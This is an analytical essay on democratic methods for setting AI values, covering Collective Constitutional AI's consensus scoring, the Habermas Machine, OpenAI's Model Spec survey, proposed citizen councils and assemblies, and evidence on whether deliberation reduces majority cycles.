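The philosopher Iason Gabriel thinks the main task is to find principles for AI that people with different moral views can regard as fair, not to discover the true moral theory. Even someone who had discovered the true theory might be unable to convince everyone else, and building it into a powerful system would impose it on them.

Gabriel first looks for principles that people already share, even if they accept them for different reasons. Human rights are his leading candidate. One person may support human rights because they believe human life is sacred, and another because these rights reduce suffering. Such a consensus would give the villagers a reason not to persecute the family, and that reason wouldn't depend on a vote or a complete moral theory.

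However, consensus tends to be strongest on what nobody should do, and it offers little help in deciding how fast cars should travel. It can also be superficial. In 2019, Anna Jobin and colleagues examined 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI and found that the guidelines were converging on principles such as fairness and privacy, but that interpretations of these principles differed substantially.

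Gabriel also considers John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Someone who didn't know whether they would be a fast driver, a child or a person born next century could not favour a rule merely because it suited their own group. Gabriel expects that people in this position would want AI to be safe. He suggests more tentatively that they would also want humans to keep some control and the worst-off to benefit. Because nobody actually makes this choice, the thought experiment can help to show that a principle is fair, but not that anyone has agreed to it.

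Voting on principles would let people actually agree to them, which Gabriel thinks could add legitimacy. He acknowledges that the paradoxes of social choice may then return, and suggests combining the approaches. The town might first agree that nobody should face a serious risk just to save others a few minutes, then vote on the speeds that meet this condition. The second vote would be much like the one about the garden, because the majority would be choosing between options that wrong nobody. People would still disagree about which risks are serious, and whoever settled that would decide how many speeds were left to vote on.

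## Public deliberation as a way to set an AI system's values

Poll respondents usually choose between options somebody else wrote. Developers could give the public a larger role by letting people propose, discuss and revise rules for an AI system before voting on them. Since 2023, several groups have tried some of these steps. Some projects concern what a model should treat as right when it answers a user, while others concern how society should govern AI, such as how fast companies should develop it. The difference matters because chatbots can follow different rules, but everyone has to live with the same pace of development.

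### Collective Constitutional AI

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, and the Collective Intelligence Project wrote a constitution for a chatbot with the public's help. They recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that was representative by age, gender, income and region, though not necessarily by race, which their survey company did not track. They excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because a trial without this filter had produced poor data.

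Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. Each person had to vote on 30 statements before adding one. The organisers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the model had no way to report anything.

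A statement needed more than a majority to enter the constitution. Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted. Each statement $s$ then received a score for *group-aware consensus*:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

This is the product of the estimated shares of each group $g$ that agree with the statement. Suppose one group has 700 people and the other has 300.

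| Statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 98% | 50% | 83.6% | 0.49 |
| Second | 76% | 98% | 82.6% | 0.74 |

The cut-off was 0.723, so the second statement enters the constitution and the first does not, although the first has more support overall. Since no group's share can exceed 100%, every accepted statement had the support of at least 72.3% of each group. A majority of all participants was not enough, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

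The rule protects only the groups that the software finds. If the smaller group included 30 wheelchair users who all rejected a statement that everyone else accepted, the statement would score 0.90 and pass easily. Having more groups also makes it harder for a statement to pass. A statement with 86% support in every group scores 0.74 with two groups, but with three it would score 0.64 and fail.

Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so the organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they also had 95, which made the two documents easier to compare. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

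Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. About half the ideas in the two documents overlapped, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. The two models did equally well at mathematics and language, and human raters found them about equally helpful. The raters' scores for harmlessness differed slightly, but the paper labels them inconsistently, so it is unclear which model scored higher.

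On questions from American opinion surveys, the public model's answers were 2–3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give political opinions. A person may well prefer an impartial chatbot to one that shares their politics. Developers who poll people's moral judgements and train a model to repeat them could therefore produce a chatbot that those people would not choose.

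The high cut-off also works like a supermajority rule. If everyone had voted on every statement and held consistent views, no three accepted statements could contradict each other. But compatible principles can still conflict in practice. The public constitution calls for both the friendliest response and the most objective one, but when a user shares a bad poem, the friendliest response may not be the most objective. Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve such conflicts. They also did not measure how closely it followed particular principles, and *C3AI* (2025), a paper on writing and testing constitutions, still described that question as uninvestigated.

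### The Habermas Machine

Polis lets people vote on each other's statements but doesn't help them combine their reasons. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that researchers at Google DeepMind built to help people do this. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Participants used it to discuss British political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Nobody used the results to train a chatbot's values, though developers could use the same method for that.

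In a group of about five people who never talk to each other directly, each member privately writes a paragraph giving their opinion. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses a voting rule to combine the predicted rankings. Near-duplicate drafts cannot distort this rule, which avoids the problem that arose when an engineer listed two barriers as separate options. Members then rank a few of the drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system drafts new statements in response, and the members vote again.

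The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, most recruited through an online platform. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a later paper on AI and deliberation, calls the whole sample representative, but only 200 participants were part of a representative sample.

To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers trained one member of each of 75 groups to write group statements and promised a large bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the system's statements 56% of the time, a modest lead over amateurs. In other groups, members preferred statements revised after criticism to the originals 64–68% of the time.

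Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the share of a group on the smaller side of a question from the share on the larger side. A group split four to one scores 60 points. Scores rose by about eight points on average after people used the system. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Scores didn't rise when people only read and rated each other's opinions, so the group statements seem to have caused the increase. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement won, which suggests that the statement need not come from an AI system.

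Minorities gained influence over the wording of the group statements, but after the discussions they would probably have lost a vote on the policy by a larger margin than before. Where a group disagreed, 29% of its members held the minority view on average, and the first group statements gave their written opinions the same weight. After the criticisms, that weight rose to 36%. But as members' own positions shifted, the majority grew more often than the minority did, in 29–32% of these discussions compared with 20–26%.

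The 200 people in the representative sample met online for three weekly one-hour sessions, in a simplified version of a citizens' assembly. In a full assembly, randomly selected citizens usually hear from experts before making recommendations, but these sessions included no experts. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from a minority of 39% to a majority of 51%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that a slant in the system's statements caused the shifts. But nobody checked the participants' factual claims, so it is hard to know whether people became better informed or simply came to agree more.

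### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI has collected public views on its Model Spec, a document that states how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. Roughly a third were in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. Each person considered 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their rankings.

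OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same responses by the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Nobody had asked the participants to read the Model Spec, so this figure doesn't measure whether they approved of it. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model had learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Model Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from what the model had learned about people rather than from what the document says.

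Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A researcher and an AI model separately drafted changes to the Model Spec that would reduce them, and OpenAI staff decided which to accept. According to a summary on the website LLMBase, OpenAI adopted a clarification about political content, declined to allow tailored political content, and deferred a change that would allow erotica for adults.

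OpenAI had a serious reason for caution. Participants judged one response at a time, and a single persuasive political message may look harmless even if a rule permitting such messages would allow manipulation on a huge scale. But participants never heard this reason, so they could not answer it or change their minds. OpenAI drafted and reviewed the proposals itself, using the participants' judgements as evidence, and did not ask them whether the final versions matched their intentions.

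OpenAI has since said in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in public feedback of this kind, though it does not promise there to follow the public's recommendations.

### Two proposals from 2026

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes giving the public formal power over what models treat as right. The United States would select 100 citizens at random to serve on a council for two years, after three months of training. The council would choose three constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations, and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. A federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would test how models trained on each one behaved. Companies could sell models to the federal government only if the models followed one of the three constitutions, but they could use other constitutions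 elsewhere.

A choice between complete documents, like a vote on a drafted bill, avoids some of the contradictions between majority verdicts. Later councils could also amend or replace the constitutions. Offering three constitutions reduces the need to impose one set of values on everyone, but only with a suitable voting rule. If each member voted for three documents and the top three won, 51 members who voted the same way could choose all three. A proportional rule could guarantee one of the three places to any 26 members who agreed on a document.

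Random selection would usually include minorities of moderate size. A group making up 5% of the population would be missing from fewer than 1% of councils, but one making up 1% would be missing from 37%. People in other countries would have no seats, even though Frazier expects the council's standards to spread beyond federal contracts.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, propose a citizens' assembly on a question of governance, the pace of frontier AI development. The assembly would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. Landemore and Tang wrote in September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development. They argue that companies and countries can't simply agree to slow down, because each fears that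 its rivals will keep going.

Landemore and Tang compare the situation to a *stag hunt*, a game in which everyone does best if all cooperate, but each player cooperates only if they trust the others to do the same. Suppose a company gains 3 if it and its rival both slow down, 0 if it slows down alone, and 2 if it races, whatever its rival does. It should slow down if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do so. They think this trust requires both verification and a witness whom all sides find credible. Evaluators whom the companies bring in, and who apply the companies' own risk thresholds, would not be credible enough to reassure a rival.

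The argument depends on how much a company would gain by racing alone. If it would gain 4 by racing while its rival slowed down, it would want to race even if it trusted the rival completely, and an assembly that could not enforce its decisions would not change that. But if Landemore and Tang are right about the incentives, people with no stake in winning the race could be more credible judges of an acceptable pace than the competitors. A decision about pace would still not settle what the resulting models should treat as right.

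### Does discussion prevent majority cycles?

Some of the best evidence on how discussion affects people's views comes from deliberative polls. The organisers survey a random sample of people, send them balanced briefing materials, and bring them together for a weekend. Participants talk in small groups with trained moderators, question experts who disagree with each other, and then answer the original questions again.

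List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, used these polls to test whether discussion makes preferences more nearly single-peaked, which makes majority cycles less likely. They looked for the largest set of people whose rankings fit along a single line, and divided its size $m$ by the total number of people $n$:

$$S = \frac{m}{n}.$$

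For Ana, Ben and Cara, who disagreed about how to allocate a scarce treatment, $S$ is 2/3, the lowest possible value with three options and no ties. Suppose that, after talking, they all place the options on a line from equal chances to best results, with the lottery at one end, "sickest" in the middle and "most benefit" at the other. Ben still puts "most benefit" first, but he now prefers "sickest" to the lottery because it is closer to his first choice. $S$ rises to 1, the cycle disappears and "sickest" beats both alternatives, although nobody has changed their first choice.

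List and colleagues found that preferences generally moved closer to being single-peaked. The change was larger on issues that had received less public attention, and among people who seemed to have learned more. Agreement about what to do did not generally increase, so the change was not a by-product of such agreement.

These comparisons don't show how much of the change came from the discussions, since participants had also read briefings and talked to friends. Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues (2010), in *Disaggregating Deliberation’s Effects*, separated these influences in a poll held in Connecticut in 2002. They randomly assigned half the groups to start with a local airport and half to start with sharing tax revenue between towns, then questioned everyone before the groups swapped subjects. The formal discussions accounted for much of the poll's effect on one issue but not the other. They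 suggest that discussion has larger effects on less prominent issues.

Simulations give some reasons for caution about deliberation. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy find that discussion can create majority cycles instead of removing them if people are strongly biased towards their own opinions. *Nature and statistics of majority rankings in a dynamical model* (2007) describes simulated people who adopt the majority view among others with similar rankings. Cycles became less common only when people took account of a wide enough range of others, but this also caused herding, which left fewer distinct rankings. Herding would make people's errors less independent, which would weaken the case for majority rule based on Condorcet's jury theorem.

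Discussion would probably help most with unfamiliar questions, such as how a chatbot should treat a user's private information. It may do less for old moral disputes, where most people have already heard the arguments. It also gives people with a lot at stake a chance to explain why, which a vote alone does not. But a persistent minority can still lose the final vote every time, and discussion does not remove the incentive to exaggerate. In the Habermas Machine, for example, criticism tended to move the group statement towards the minority, so members who knew this might overstate their objections.

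### Problems that remain

People who agree to take part may differ from those who don't. In the Connecticut poll, only 133 of the 1,032 people interviewed attended the weekend. Those who did were broadly representative, though somewhat better educated than the rest. AI mediation could make the problem worse. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* reports that, in a study of 1,850 Germans, people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. An AI-mediated assembly on the values of AI systems might therefore leave out many of the people who object most strongly to those systems.

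Facilitators also influence the result. In the Habermas Machine, participants can vote only on the drafts the system gives them. A follow-up essay by its developers, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, acknowledges that the original design did not ensure a representative range of drafts. The essay also warns that the model that predicts people's rankings may be less accurate for people who write non-standard English. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) proposes a voting condition that would guarantee minorities some influence and let them avoid the statements they most dislike.

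Larger groups would depend even more on the system. The essay suggests dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and combining the tables' statements in two further stages. People could check each stage, but if one person at every table held a view, it might disappear in the first stage even though 100 people shared it. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because reading and replying takes more time than most people can spare. The participants would then have even less chance to learn from each other, and the result would again depend on predictions of what they would say.

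A group can also reach agreement by being vague. In their essay, the developers warn that seeking the approval of very large groups could produce short, bland statements. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), the critic Volpe argues that Habermas never held that deliberation should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. Such a statement can be useful in politics, but a chatbot cannot use it to decide how to answer a user's question.

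Collective Constitutional AI has a similar difficulty, because its scoring rule favours statements that nearly everyone can accept. Most people want a chatbot to be objective, but they may disagree about what an objective answer on abortion would be. Organisers could check for this by asking participants who have agreed on a principle to apply it to specific cases. If their answers differ, they have not yet settled what the model should do.

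Finally, developers decide what to do with the results. According to Anthropic's 2024 model card for Claude 3, the company added to Claude's constitution one principle from its public exercise, about being understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Frazier wrote in June 2026 that no formal democratic oversight had shaped Claude's constitution or the equivalent rules at other leading companies. His council would limit developers' control by tying federal contracts to the council's choices. A company could also limit its own control by promising in advance to adopt any principle that passed a stated threshold and letting an outside body decide whether an exception was justified.
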